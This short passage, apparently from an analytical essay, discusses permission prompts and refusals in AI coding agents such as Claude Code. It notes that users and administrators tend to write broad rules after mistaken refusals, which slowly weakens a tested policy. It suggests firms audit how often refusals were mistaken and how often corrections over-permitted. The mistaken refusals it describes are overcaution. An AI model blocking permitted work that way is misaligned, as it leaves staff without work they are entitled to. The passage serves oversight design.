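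The nearest evidence from everyday use is that many Claude Code users wrote broad rules to avoid permission prompts, though these were their own rules rather than a firm's policy. If administrators also respond to refusals by writing broad rules, a policy that performed well in a test will gradually stop protecting the firm. A firm could check its records for this by counting how many refusals were mistakes, how long staff took to correct each one, and how often the correction permitted more than the blocked task needed.
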